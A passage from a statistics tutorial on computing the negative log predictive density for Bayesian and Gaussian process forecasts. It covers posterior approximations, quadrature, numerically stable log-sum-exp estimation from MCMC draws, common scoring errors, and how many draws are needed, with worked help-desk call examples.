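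For counts, the answer depends on how the modeller describes the uncertain rate. A gamma prior on a Poisson rate produces a gamma posterior. If that posterior has shape a and rate parameter b, the predictive distribution is a negative binomial:

p(y | D) = [Γ(y + a) / (Γ(a) y!)] · (b/(1 + b))^a · (1/(1 + b))^y

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Take the help desk again, with a = 4 and b = 1, so that the call rate has a mean of 4 and a variance of 4. The formula gives 9 calls a probability of 0.0269, against 0.0132 for the plug-in rate of 4.

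If the log rate is Gaussian instead, the predictive probability has no closed form. With the Gaussian chosen so that the rate again has mean 4 and variance 4, numerical integration gives a probability of 0.0248 for 9 calls. The two forecasts differ little, but many modellers accept the extra computation because a Gaussian process on the log rate can let data from one hour or place inform the estimates for its neighbours.

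The name "negative binomial" can mislead here, because Shang and Chan also use it as a likelihood, with a Gaussian latent function f controlling its mean. The predictive density for that model requires another average over f, which has no closed form.

The same distinction applies to the Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Averaging Gaussian noise over an unknown variance gives a Student-t in closed form if the variance has an inverse-gamma posterior. If the noise itself is Student-t and its centre has a Gaussian posterior, the average has no closed form.

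The last row of the table has two latent functions, one for the mean and one for the log noise variance g. If their posteriors are independent Gaussians, averaging over the mean gives a Gaussian with variance σ² + e^g, which leaves only a one-dimensional integral over g. Suppose the mean is exactly 0 and g has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An outcome of 3 then scores 4.040, compared with 5.419 for a plug-in forecast with a noise variance of 1.

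### How to approximate the posterior

Four methods for approximating the posterior are common. The Laplace approximation finds the posterior's mode (its peak) and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature there. Expectation propagation (EP) replaces each observation's likelihood with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors in turn until the means and variances agree. Variational inference searches a chosen family of distributions, often Gaussians, for the member q with the smallest KL(q‖posterior). Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces a long series of posterior draws instead of a fitted distribution.

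The first three methods, when they use a Gaussian, supply a mean vector m and a covariance matrix A for the latent values at the training inputs. For a Gaussian process with prior mean zero, Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, convert these to the latent mean and variance at a test input:

μ = kᵀK⁻¹m

σ² = k₀ − kᵀ(K⁻¹ − K⁻¹AK⁻¹)k

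Here K is the prior covariance matrix of the training latents, k is the vector of their prior covariances with the test latent, and k₀ is the test latent's prior variance. The scoring step uses only μ, σ² and the likelihood.

After MCMC, we estimate the predictive density by averaging the likelihood over the draws. In Gaussian process classification with a probit likelihood, we don't need to sample the test latent. It is Gaussian given a draw of the training latents, so the probit formula gives the predictive probability for that draw exactly. *Pseudo-Marginal Bayesian Inference for Gaussian Processes* averages these probabilities over the draws. It also samples the kernel's hyperparameters, so the forecasts reflect uncertainty about them.

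Kuss and Rasmussen use a one-dimensional example to show how the approximations differ. The latent value has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and the only observation is a success under a probit link. The success nearly rules out strongly negative values but hardly restricts positive ones, so the posterior is skewed, with its mode well below its mean. The table extends their example to the probability of a second success at the same input.

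| Posterior | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Probability of success | Score if it succeeds | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.85 | 2.34 | 0.767 | 0.266 | 1.456 |
| EP | 3.91 | 3.11 | 0.884 | 0.123 | 2.156 |
| Exact | 3.91 | 3.11 | 0.911 | 0.093 | 2.424 |

Laplace gives too low a probability because it centres its Gaussian on the mode. EP matches the exact mean and variance but not the skew, so its probability is still slightly too low. An infinitely long MCMC run would give 0.911.

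The gap can be much larger with real data. When Kuss and Rasmussen classified handwritten 3s and 5s, the Laplace approximation put the probability of one class at about 18% for one image, while EP put it below 0.1%. The estimate from the 9,000 MCMC draws was close to EP's.

Classification accuracy misses most errors in a probit forecast's probabilities, because the forecast favours "yes" whenever the latent mean is positive, regardless of the mean's size or the latent variance. Kuss and Rasmussen predicted the sex of 200 crabs with Laplace, EP and a support vector machine whose output they converted to probabilities. All three had an error rate of 2.0%, but EP's NLPD was 0.157 nats lower than Laplace's and 0.597 nats lower than the support vector machine's. Part of the difference between Laplace and EP may come from the kernel settings, because Kuss and Rasmussen selected them separately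 for each method.

*Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) compares more methods and recommends EP for yes/no outcomes unless computing time is very short. That advice does not extend to every likelihood. In a summer-school lecture, *Gaussian processes & non-Gaussian likelihoods*, John (2024) warns that with likelihoods such as the Student-t, Laplace may not converge and EP can produce invalid updates. The logarithm of these likelihoods does not curve downwards everywhere, so the posterior can have several peaks. According to John, variational inference works with any likelihood but tends to underestimate the posterior variance. MCMC is the most accurate of the four methods and the slowest.

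### Gauss–Hermite quadrature

Once the latent value has a Gaussian posterior, a weighted sum can replace the remaining integral. Gauss–Hermite quadrature evaluates the likelihood at K chosen values of f:

∫ p(y | f) N(f; μ, σ²) df ≈ (1/√π) Σ wᵢ p(y | μ + √2 σ xᵢ)

The points xᵢ and weights wᵢ are the same for every problem, and numerical software supplies them. The sum is exact if the likelihood is a polynomial in f of degree 2K − 1 or less, so it is very accurate for smooth likelihoods.

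With K = 3, the sum puts weight 2/3 on f = μ and 1/6 on each of μ ± 1.732σ. For the logit example with mean and variance 1, the likelihoods at these points are 0.731, 0.939 and 0.325, and their weighted average is 0.6980, compared with the exact value of 0.6967. Using five points reduces the error to about 0.00005. Random sampling would need more than ten million independent draws for a standard error that small.

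Quadrature is usually the better choice for one or two latent dimensions. It is fast, and it gives the same answer every time, so it adds no random noise to a comparison between models. But the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 20 points per dimension, quadrature needs 400 evaluations in two dimensions and about 10 trillion in ten.

Classifying images of the ten digits typically requires one latent function per digit, so the predictive density is an integral over ten dimensions. *Generic Inference in Latent Gaussian Process Models* (Bonilla, Krauth and Dezfouli, 2019) estimates this integral by sampling when a model has several latent functions. Joint scores also involve high-dimensional integrals, because each test point adds a latent dimension. Sampling is also the natural choice when MCMC has already produced draws and there is no Gaussian to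 integrate over.

Even in one dimension, quadrature can fail if the likelihood is much narrower than the posterior. With Gaussian noise, the estimate can be compared with the exact score. If the latent value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the outcome is 1, the exact score is 1.419. Three quadrature points all miss the likelihood's narrow peak and give 27.2. With 20 points, one lands almost on the peak and gets too much weight for the peak's width, so the estimate is 0.530. A Poisson likelihood with a large count can be just as narrow.

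Doubling K and checking whether the score changes is a test that takes little compute. If the score changes, the remedy is to centre the points on the peak of the likelihood times the posterior and match their spread to the peak's width. Neither adding points nor placing them better corrects a poor posterior approximation. In the table above, exact integration over EP's Gaussian still gives 0.884 instead of 0.911.

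### A better NLPD does not show a better posterior

Papers that propose a new approximation method often report that it has a better NLPD than older ones. A better NLPD is good evidence of better forecasts, but Deshpande and colleagues show that it can be misleading about how closely the method approximates the posterior.

In their first experiment, 100 observations follow a line with slope 1, and the noise variance increases with x. The fitted model is also a line, but it assumes a constant noise variance of 1. Its exact posterior has a formula, so they could compare approximations against it. They started from a Gaussian almost identical to the exact posterior, then multiplied its variance by up to 30.

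On 10,000 test points, the score improved as the approximation got worse. The exact 95% interval for the slope is [0.63, 1.07], while the best-scoring approximation gives [−0.29, 1.99]. Someone who wanted to know whether x affects y would conclude from the exact posterior that it does, but couldn't tell from the best-scoring approximation because its interval includes zero.

Multiplying the posterior variance by 30 improves the forecasts because the model assumes too little noise. The true noise variance averages about 1.81 over the test inputs, but the predictive variance under the exact posterior averages only about 1.02, because parameter uncertainty adds very little to the assumed noise. Inflating the posterior variance raises that average to about 1.68. The added uncertainty about the line makes up for the missing noise, but it ruins the inference about the slope.

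Ordinary tuning can have much the same effect as deliberately multiplying a posterior variance by 30. In a second experiment, Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 500 observations from a curve with an x² term. They approximated the posterior with SWAG, a method that runs an optimiser with a high learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the parameter values it visits. Of the five learning rates they tried, the one with the best test score gave the worst approximation. Its 95% interval for the slope was [−4.46, 0.74], while the exact interval was [−1.96, −1.79].

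The model was wrong in both experiments, but Deshpande and colleagues also give an example in which the likelihood is correct. They drew ten observations from the line y = −2x − 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.25, and fitted a linear model with that same noise level. Several approximations wider than the exact posterior still scored better than it did. For two of them, the 95% intervals for the score did not overlap with the exact posterior's. Widening the approximation further eventually made the score worse.

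With only ten observations, the exact posterior can be centred some way from the true parameters. A wider distribution may then put more probability near them and achieve a lower NLPD, because NLPD measures how close a forecast is to the process that generated the data. If the model is correct, the exact posterior's forecast converges to that process as the training data grow, under mild conditions, so the effect should fade.

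The example uses one data set, and its true line is unusual under the model's prior. Only about 2.5% of lines drawn from the prior would be as far from its centre. If the experiment were repeated many times, with a new true line drawn from the prior each time, no approximation could have a lower average NLPD than the exact posterior. This follows from propriety, because the exact predictive distribution is then the true distribution of the next observation given the training data. If the model is wrong, an approximation may have a lower average NLPD.

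An approximation that predicts better than the exact posterior is welcome to someone who only wants forecasts, but someone who wants to interpret a slope needs a different test. Deshpande and colleagues suggest comparing the approximation with a long MCMC run, or with the exact posterior in a model where it has a formula. They also suggest simulation-based calibration, which draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and checks whether the approximate posteriors cover the true parameters as often as they should.

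## Estimating the score from posterior draws

The NLPD can be estimated from the posterior draws of an MCMC run. Averaging the likelihood of a test observation over the draws estimates its predictive density, so the density doesn't need a closed form. The logarithm must come after the average over draws and before the average over test points, and misplacing it is the usual mistake.

### The algorithm

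1. Draw S values θ₁, …, θ_S from the posterior given the training data.
2. For every test observation yₙ and every draw θₛ, compute the log-likelihood log p(yₙ | θₛ).
3. For each test observation, average the likelihoods (not their logarithms) over the S draws.
4. Take minus the logarithm of each average.
5. Average the results over the N test observations.

In one line,

NLPD ≈ −(1/N) Σₙ log [(1/S) Σₛ p(yₙ | θₛ)]

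In Gaussian processes and similar models, θₛ includes a draw of the latent value at the test input. The fit must not use the test outcomes, but Stan's *Evaluating posterior predictive densities* points out that it can use the test inputs, since only the outcomes are unknown when the forecast is made.

Suppose a help desk receives 3 calls in a test hour, and five posterior draws of its call rate are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 calls per hour. Five draws are too few in practice, but they keep the arithmetic short.

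| Draw of the rate | Likelihood of 3 calls | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0613 | −2.792 |
| 2 | 0.1804 | −1.712 |
| 3 | 0.2240 | −1.496 |
| 4 | 0.1954 | −1.633 |
| 6 | 0.0892 | −2.416 |
| Mean | 0.1501 | −2.010 |

The estimated predictive probability of 3 calls is 0.1501, and the score is −log 0.1501 = 1.897. If a second test hour has 5 calls, the average probability of that count over the same draws is 0.0914, and the score is 2.393. The NLPD over the two hours is the mean of the two scores, 2.145.

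The sample code on the Stan page instead adds up the log-likelihoods of all the test points within each draw, then averages over draws. The result is the joint score, which for these two hours is 4.211, or 2.106 per hour. To get separate scores, the program has to store one log-likelihood for each test point in each draw.

The log-likelihood must include all its constants. Software often drops them while fitting because they don't affect the posterior. For a Poisson count of 3, leaving out the factorial lowers the score by log 6, from 1.897 to 0.105. The error is the same for every Poisson model of the same data, so it doesn't affect comparisons among them, but it invalidates a comparison with a model that keeps its constants.

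Sometimes the only draws available come from a fit that included the observation to be scored. Including it shifts the draws towards values of θ that predict it well. If the observations are independent given θ, weighting each draw by 1/p(y | θₛ) corrects for this. The weighted average of the likelihoods is their harmonic mean, which is 0.117 for the five draws above, giving a score of 2.143 instead of 1.897. The estimate is unstable because the draws with the smallest likelihoods get the largest weights.

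### Log-sum-exp

Step 3 uses likelihoods, which can be too small for a computer to store. The Stan Development Team's *Stan User’s Guide* gives the smallest positive number in double precision, the standard format for decimal numbers, as about 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴. A log-likelihood of −800 corresponds to a likelihood of about 10⁻³⁴⁷, which the computer rounds to zero. This is called underflow. If the likelihood underflows for every draw, the average is zero and the score is infinite.

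The remedy is to subtract the largest log-likelihood before exponentiating and add it back afterwards. Write ℓₛ for the log-likelihood under draw s, and M for the largest of them. Taking the factor e^M out of the sum gives

log [(1/S) Σ exp(ℓₛ)] = M + log [Σ exp(ℓₛ − M)] − log S

The first two terms on the right are the log-sum-exp function, which most numerical software provides. The largest term in the sum is now exactly 1, so the sum can't underflow to zero. Terms far smaller than 1 may still round to zero, but they are too small to noticeably change the sum.

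For the five draws, M is −1.496. The exponentials are 0.274, 0.805, 1, 0.872 and 0.398, and their sum is 3.349. The log of the average is −1.496 + 1.209 − 1.609 = −1.897, the same as before. With three draws whose log-likelihoods are −800, −801 and −805, the direct method returns an infinite score and the stable method returns 800.78.

A single observation can have a log-likelihood of −800 if it lies 40 standard deviations from the mean of a Gaussian. Joint log-likelihoods get that low much more easily. The *User's Guide* notes that the product of about 350 likelihoods underflows if each is below 0.1. Joint densities can also be too large to store. A thousand measurements with a correctly forecast standard deviation of 0.1 have a joint log density of about 884, and double precision can't represent anything above about e^709. Subtracting M prevents this overflow too.

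*Fixing numerical underflow in WAIC calculation in Stan*, a blog post, describes a function for computing WAIC, which estimates predictive performance from the training data. The function exponentiated the log-likelihoods, averaged the results and took the logarithm. For at least one observation, the log-likelihoods were so low that their exponentials underflowed to zero, so the total log predictive density came out as minus infinity and several other results as "not a number". Switching to log-sum-exp fixed the problem.

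An older edition of Stan's *Evaluating posterior predictive densities* leaves out the logarithm in front of the sum, so copying its formula gives the wrong score. In the call example, it gives a log probability of −1.496 + 3.349 − 1.609 = 0.244, and so a score of −0.244. The mistake is easy to notice here because the score for a count can't be negative. With a continuous outcome, the score can be negative, so the mistake might go unnoticed.

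### Averaging the logarithms

The most common error is to average the log-likelihoods over the draws, which gives a score of 2.010 in the example instead of 1.897. This is an easy mistake because software usually stores log-likelihoods, and their mean is the obvious summary.

Averaging the log likelihoods gives a score at least as high as the correct method, which averages the likelihoods before taking the log. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logs is at most the log of the average, and negating both reverses the inequality. The two scores are equal only if every draw gives the observation the same likelihood.

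The gap has no upper limit, because a single draw with a tiny likelihood can dominate an average of logs. If the first draw of the rate were 0.01 instead of 1, the correct score would rise only from 1.897 to 1.982, but the average of the negative logs would rise from 2.010 to 4.575.

Averaging the logs amounts to scoring the geometric mean of the likelihoods, which is not a probability distribution. For the five draws, the geometric means sum to only 0.608 over all possible counts, and this shortfall from 1 adds 0.498 nats to every score.

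This penalty grows with the posterior uncertainty, so it doesn't cancel in a comparison between models, and a model can reduce it by understating its uncertainty. Suppose the measurement noise has variance 1, and one model's posterior for the underlying value is a calibrated Gaussian, also with variance 1. A second model has the same posterior mean but zero posterior variance. The table gives their expected scores.

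| Posterior variance | Correct order | Average of the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 1.766 | 2.419 |
| 0 (overconfident) | 1.919 | 1.919 |

The correct order, taking the log of the average, favours the honest model by 0.153 nats, while averaging the logs favours the overconfident one by 0.5 nats. Averaging the logs is therefore an improper way to score a posterior. *Proper posterior prediction scores*, a user guide for the R spatial modelling package inlabru, makes the same point about squared error. Averaging the squared error over posterior draws gives the squared error of the posterior mean plus the posterior variance, so an artificially small variance improves the result. The guide estimates the log score of a Poisson model in the correct order, averaging the Poisson probability over 2,000 draws and then taking the logarithm. Its code returns the log probability, so the user has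 to change the sign to get the NLPD.

When fitting a model, as opposed to scoring it, it is legitimate to take the logarithm either before or after averaging over the posterior. The ordinary Bayesian posterior minimises the sum of the negative log-likelihood of the training data, averaged over the posterior, and the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026), in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, keep the KL term but average the likelihood of each training point before taking its logarithm. The two methods differ most when no single function describes the data. If the points follow two separate branches, for example, the ordinary posterior concentrates on one curve between them, while the new method represents both branches.

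Lau and colleagues tested both methods on traffic speeds from a road network in San Jose and scored them by the logarithm of the averaged density. With 200 sensors for training, the held-out NLPD was 1.13 for the ordinary Gaussian process and 1.00 for the new method. With 275, the scores were 1.11 and 0.89. The predictive means were almost identical, so nearly all the gain came from the widths and shapes of the forecasts.

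### Plugging in the mean rate

Another shortcut is to average the draws and compute a single likelihood from the mean. The mean of the five rates is 3.2, and a Poisson distribution with that rate gives 3 calls a probability of 0.2226, for a score of 1.502. This looks better than the correct score of 1.897, but for some other counts the shortcut gives a worse score than the correct method.

| Calls in the test hour | Correct score | Average of the logs | Plug-in rate of 3.2 |
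|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.165 | 3.200 | 3.200 |
| 3 | 1.897 | 2.010 | 1.502 |
| 9 | 4.075 | 7.056 | 5.533 |

The plug-in error has no fixed sign because each forecast's probabilities add up to one over all possible counts. If the plug-in forecast gives some counts more probability, it must give others less. Here it gives more to counts near 3.2 and less to those far away.

Jensen's inequality explains the pattern. The Poisson probability of y calls, as a function of the rate, curves downwards between y − √y and y + √y and upwards elsewhere. For 9 calls, it curves downwards between rates of 6 and 12. None of the five draws is above 6, so they all lie where it curves upwards. The average of the likelihoods therefore exceeds the likelihood at the average rate, and the plug-in score is worse. For 3 calls, it curves downwards between about 1.3 and 4.7, a range that contains three of the draws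 and the mean of all five. The effect of these three draws outweighs that of the other two, so the plug-in score is better.

A test set with few extreme outcomes can therefore make the plug-in forecast look better than the averaged forecast. But if the averaged forecast is correct, the plug-in forecast has a worse expected score, because the score is proper.

The plug-in score also depends on the scale used for averaging. Averaging the log rates and exponentiating gives a rate of 2.70 instead of 3.2, which changes the score for 9 calls from 5.533 to 6.558. The correct method avoids this problem because the likelihood under each draw is the same whether the software stores the rate or its logarithm.

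A model whose predictive density has a closed form is a good test of the code. If the posterior for the rate is a gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate parameter 1, as in an earlier example, the exact score for 9 calls is 3.617. With enough draws, correct code gives a value close to 3.617. Code that averages the log densities approaches 5.497, and code that plugs in the mean rate approaches 4.325.

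### When only simulated outcomes are available

Some forecasts consist only of simulated outcomes, with no likelihood to evaluate. Weather ensembles are one example. A Bayesian modeller may also have saved simulated future values but not the parameter draws that generated them. Krüger and colleagues add the case where the forecast quantity is a complicated transformation of what the model describes, so its distribution has no formula even when the parameters are known.

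For counts, the share of simulated outcomes equal to the observed value estimates its probability. This works well for common values but badly for rare ones. If the observed count has a forecast probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 simulated outcomes equals it, which would make the estimated score infinite.

Continuous simulated outcomes almost never equal the observed value, so the scorer has to fit a density to them. A kernel density estimate places a bell curve on each simulated outcome and averages the curves. The scorer also chooses the curves' width, called the bandwidth. Krüger and colleagues use a standard rule that sets it to 1.06 times the standard deviation of the simulated outcomes, divided by the fifth root of the number of outcomes.

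Kernel estimates are least reliable in the tails, where the log score is most sensitive and a single outcome can decide a comparison between two models. For example, if the forecast is a standard normal distribution and the observed outcome is 5, the exact score is 13.4. With 1,000 draws, the bandwidth is about 0.27 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the largest draw. If the largest draw is 3.2, the estimated score is about 29, and if it is 3.6, the estimated score is about 20. Doubling the bandwidth would reduce the estimate of 29 to below 13.

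### Parameter draws against simulated outcomes

Krüger and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation where they knew the exact predictive distribution. They simulated a chain of variances in which each draw depended on the one before, as in MCMC, and drew one outcome from a Gaussian with each variance. In their main setting, the exact predictive distribution is a Student-t with 14 degrees of freedom. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and measured the KL divergence from the exact distribution to each estimate, which is how much the approximation raises the expected NLPD.

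Averaging the Gaussian densities over the parameter draws, called the mixture-of-parameters method, performed best by a wide margin. With 50 draws it had a lower median divergence than a kernel estimate from 20,000 simulated outcomes. Under CRPS it needed 150 draws to do the same. The kernel estimate's divergence varied greatly between repetitions even with large samples.

This is because each parameter draw contributes a Gaussian that extends into the tails, with a standard deviation of typically about 1.4 in this simulation. A simulated outcome contributes only a narrow bump around its own value, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 when there are 20,000 outcomes. Simulating an outcome from each parameter draw also adds randomness that the first method avoids.

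They also proved when the mixture-of-parameters method is consistent, meaning that its expected score approaches that of the exact predictive distribution as the number of draws grows. For the log score, their theorem has these conditions:

- The chain of parameter draws is stationary and ergodic, so that averages over a long run converge to averages over the posterior.
- The possible outcomes lie in a bounded interval.
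- The predictive density is continuous and positive throughout that interval.
- The density given each parameter value is continuous.

Requiring a bounded interval excludes even a Gaussian forecast, which allows every real number. Krüger and colleagues believe that the result holds more widely, and note that numerical work often truncates the range anyway. At any one outcome the average converges under the first condition alone, but the expected log score also depends on outcomes in the tails, where the estimated density might be far too small. For CRPS, the first condition and a finite mean are enough. For the log score, a kernel estimate needs all four conditions, plus others on the bandwidth and the dependence between draws that are hard to check in practice.

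Many modellers thin their MCMC output, for example by keeping only every tenth draw, to make the draws less dependent. Krüger and colleagues compared 4,000 consecutive draws, 4,000 draws thinned from 40,000, and all 40,000. The thinned sample usually performed better than the consecutive one, but the full sample outperformed the thinned one in every case. The full sample's advantage was modest for the mixture-of-parameters method and large for the kernel estimate. They conclude that thinning makes sense only for someone who needs a small sample, for instance to save storage, and uses the mixture-of-parameters method.

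They then forecast the growth of US gross domestic product (GDP) one quarter ahead, for 74 quarters from 1996 to 2014. Their model predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth and switches between two levels of noise. For each quarter they fitted it with 16 separate chains of 40,000 draws, so any difference between the chains' scores came from random sampling alone. The mixture-of-parameters scores varied least between chains at every sample size and tended to be the lowest. With small samples, the kernel scores varied substantially from chain to chain, so an analyst using them could have changed a model's score just by changing the random seed.

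The two methods give similar scores when there are many draws and the outcomes are ordinary. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, fitted a similar model with 20,000 draws and scored its forecasts for the four quarters of 2014.

| Quarter | NLPD from parameter draws | NLPD from smoothed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.01 | 3.97 |
| Second | 2.29 | 2.28 |
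| Third | 2.52 | 2.54 |
| Fourth | 1.96 | 1.98 |

The gaps of 0.01 to 0.04 nats nearly cancel in the average. The largest gap is in the first quarter, when growth had the lowest forecast density of the four quarters.

If the last step of a simulation has a known distribution, the modeller can often avoid fitting a density. For a forecast a week ahead, they can simulate the first six days and average the density of the seventh day's value over the simulated paths. Each path then serves as part of the posterior draw.

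### A fitted Gaussian and the Dawid–Sebastiani score

Another way to turn simulated outcomes into a density is to fit a single Gaussian with their mean m and standard deviation s. The NLPD of a Gaussian forecast is half its Dawid–Sebastiani score, log s² + (y − m)²/s², plus a constant, so scoring the fitted Gaussians ranks models exactly as the Dawid–Sebastiani score does. That score is proper but not strictly proper, because any forecast with the right mean and variance gets the best expected score, whatever its shape.

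Fitting a Gaussian to simulated outcomes can erase the advantage of a forecast with the correct shape. The two-peaked forecast from the discussion of RMSE, with peaks at −3 and 3, had an expected score of 1.419, against 2.531 for a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance. If the scorer simulates outcomes from each forecast and fits a Gaussian to each set, both score 2.531.

The call example shows the effect of skewness. The average of the five Poisson distributions has a mean of 3.2 and a variance of 6.16 (the mean of the rates plus their variance). A Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts about 7% of its probability below −0.5, even though counts can't be negative.

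| Calls in the test hour | Score from the averaged likelihood | Score from the fitted Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.165 | 2.659 |
| 3 | 1.897 | 1.831 |
| 9 | 4.075 | 4.558 |

The inlabru guide warns about this sensitivity to skewness, but notes that the Dawid–Sebastiani score needs only a mean and a variance, which are often easy to estimate even when the density is not.

Fitting a Gaussian causes little error on average when the forecast is nearly Gaussian. In the simulation by Krüger and colleagues, the fitted Gaussian never converges to the Student-t distribution, however many outcomes they simulate, but the expected scores differ by only 0.0044 nats in the limit. The score for an individual outcome can still be far off. An outcome five standard deviations from the mean scores 9.7 under the Student-t distribution and 13.8 under the Gaussian. Krüger and colleagues consider the method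 tolerable if its users know that they are judging only the mean and variance.

### Software that smooths by default

The function `logs_sample` in the R package scoringRules computes log scores from simulated outcomes. It always smooths the outcomes with a Gaussian kernel, chooses the bandwidth unless the user supplies one, and by default prints no message about this. Jordan and colleagues say in their paper that the estimate can be fragile in the tails, but a user who only calls the function might mistake its output for the exact score.

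The smoothing causes a visible error even well away from the tails. The introductory example scores three outcomes under a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 3, using 10,000 simulated values for each. The function returns 2.29, 2.10 and 2.04, while the exact scores are 2.240, 2.073 and 2.018. These errors of 0.02 to 0.05 nats are as large as many published differences between models.

The same package can score the average of the densities directly. For a model with Gaussian noise, the user passes the mean and standard deviation from each posterior draw to the function `logs` and chooses the normal-mixture option. Other software may fit a Gaussian instead. Jordan and colleagues note that Model Evaluation Tools, a package for checking weather forecasts, fitted a Gaussian when computing CRPS from a sample, although CRPS doesn't require a density.

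In their survey of forecasting papers based on MCMC, Krüger and colleagues list 30 that computed the log score from parameter draws and 13 that fitted a kernel or Gaussian density to simulated outcomes. Because methods vary, a paper that reports an NLPD should name the one it used, and give the bandwidth rule if it smoothed the outcomes. When neither parameter draws nor a known final step is available, Krüger and colleagues recommend scoring the simulated outcomes with CRPS, without fitting a density to them.

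## How many draws are enough

A score estimated from posterior draws changes each time the sampler runs. It changes more when the likelihood of the test observation varies more from draw to draw. A few hundred draws may be enough for an ordinary outcome, but an outcome far from the forecast, or a joint score for a whole test set, can require billions.

### The bias and standard error of one score

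Let p be the exact predictive density at a test observation, Lₛ its likelihood under draw s, and p̂ the average of S such likelihoods. By definition, p is the average likelihood over the posterior, so each Lₛ has expectation p, and p̂ is an unbiased estimate of p. Heinzel and Vitale (2025) give the proof for Monte Carlo integrals in general in *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference*, a paper on gravitational-wave data. The estimate is unbiased for p only if the draws come from the exact posterior. Draws from a Laplace or variational approximation give an unbiased estimate of that approximation's predictive density instead.

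The score itself is biased because the logarithm is curved. Let V be the relative variance, meaning the variance of the likelihood across draws divided by p², and write p̂ = p(1 + δ). The relative error δ has mean zero and, for independent draws, variance V/S. Expanding the logarithm gives

−log p̂ = −log p − δ + δ²/2 − …

On average the δ term vanishes and the δ² term leaves V/(2S). The random variation comes mainly from δ, so

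bias ≈ V/(2S)  and  standard error ≈ √(V/S)

For the help desk's five draws and an hour with 3 calls, V is about 0.22, which gives a bias of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.21. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 2,200 draws.

The bias is half the square of the standard error, so a score with a standard error of 0.1 has a bias of only 0.005. That hardly matters for a single observation, but it matters more over a large test set, where random errors can partly cancel while the biases all raise the NLPD.

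Large errors are also asymmetric. Because p̂ is never negative and its expected value is p, Markov's inequality implies that p̂ has at most an e^(−b) chance of being e^b or more times p. An estimated score therefore has at most a 5% chance of being too low by 3 nats or more, but no similar limit applies to scores that are too high.

### Correlated draws and shared draws

MCMC draws resemble their neighbours, so S of them carry less information than S independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same standard error:

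S_eff = S / (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + …)

where ρₖ is the correlation between likelihoods k steps apart in the chain. If the correlation is 0.9 at one step and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 4,000 draws are worth about 210. The formulas for the bias and the standard error then use S_eff in place of S.

The correlations must be those of the likelihood at the test observation. Software usually prints an effective sample size for each parameter, which can be much larger or smaller than the one for this likelihood. *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (2026), which models the whole shape of the predictive density with a Gaussian process, computed effective sample sizes and Monte Carlo errors for several quantities, including the density itself. The diagnostics for the density were too imprecise to distinguish the sampler's bias from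 the error of a finite run, so the paper does not claim validated posterior accuracy for the density values.

Test points usually share their draws too. A run with too many high call rates makes the scores of all busy hours too good, so the errors don't average out as independent errors would. To account for this, the standard error is calculated from one value per draw, which is the average over test points of each point's likelihood under that draw divided by the point's estimated density. The standard deviation of these values across draws, divided by √S_eff, is the Monte Carlo standard error of the NLPD.

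For the help desk's two test hours, with 3 and 5 calls, the scores have standard errors of 0.21 and 0.35. The standard error of their mean is 0.23 when the calculation accounts for the shared draws, but 0.20 if the two errors are treated as independent. The gap widens with more test points, because adding points doesn't remove the error they share. More draws don't reduce the error from having a finite test set.

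### Why surprising outcomes need so many draws

A Gaussian example shows how V depends on the outcome. Suppose the latent value f has posterior variance 1, the measurement noise has variance 1, and the outcome is d away from the forecast mean. If we set that mean to zero, the predictive density is N(d; 0, 2), the Gaussian density with mean 0 and variance 2 evaluated at d.

V also requires the average squared likelihood. Squaring a Gaussian density with variance 1 gives another Gaussian density, with variance ½, multiplied by 1/(2√π). Averaging that over f adds the latent variance of 1, so

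E[L²] = N(d; 0, 1.5) / (2√π)

Dividing by the square of the predictive density gives

1 + V = (2/√3) exp(d²/6) = 1.155 exp(d²/6)

The squared distance is in the exponent, so the number of draws grows extremely fast.

| Distance d | Exact score | V | Draws for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.266 | 0.155 | 15 |
| 3 | 3.516 | 4.2 | 420 |
| 6 | 10.266 | 465 | 46,000 |
| 9 | 21.516 | 842,000 | 84 million |

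The forecast has a standard deviation of 1.414, so the third row is an outcome 4.2 standard deviations from the mean. Half of the predictive density at that outcome comes from latent values above 3, but only one draw in 740 is that large. Half of the average squared likelihood comes from latent values above 4, and only one draw in 32,000 is that large. A sample of 1,000 will usually contain no draws above 4, and its estimate of V will then be far too low.

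Counts have the same problem. If the call rate has the gamma posterior used earlier, with shape 4 and rate parameter 1, V is 0.17 for an hour with 3 calls, 1.9 for 9 calls and 154 for 20 calls.

Such outcomes are rare for a calibrated forecast. If outcomes come from the predictive distribution, the average of V in the Gaussian case is the latent variance divided by the noise variance. That ratio is 1 here, so the average bias with 1,000 draws is about 0.0005 nats. The bias is larger when the model's latent uncertainty is large compared with the noise, or when a test outcome has low density under the forecast.

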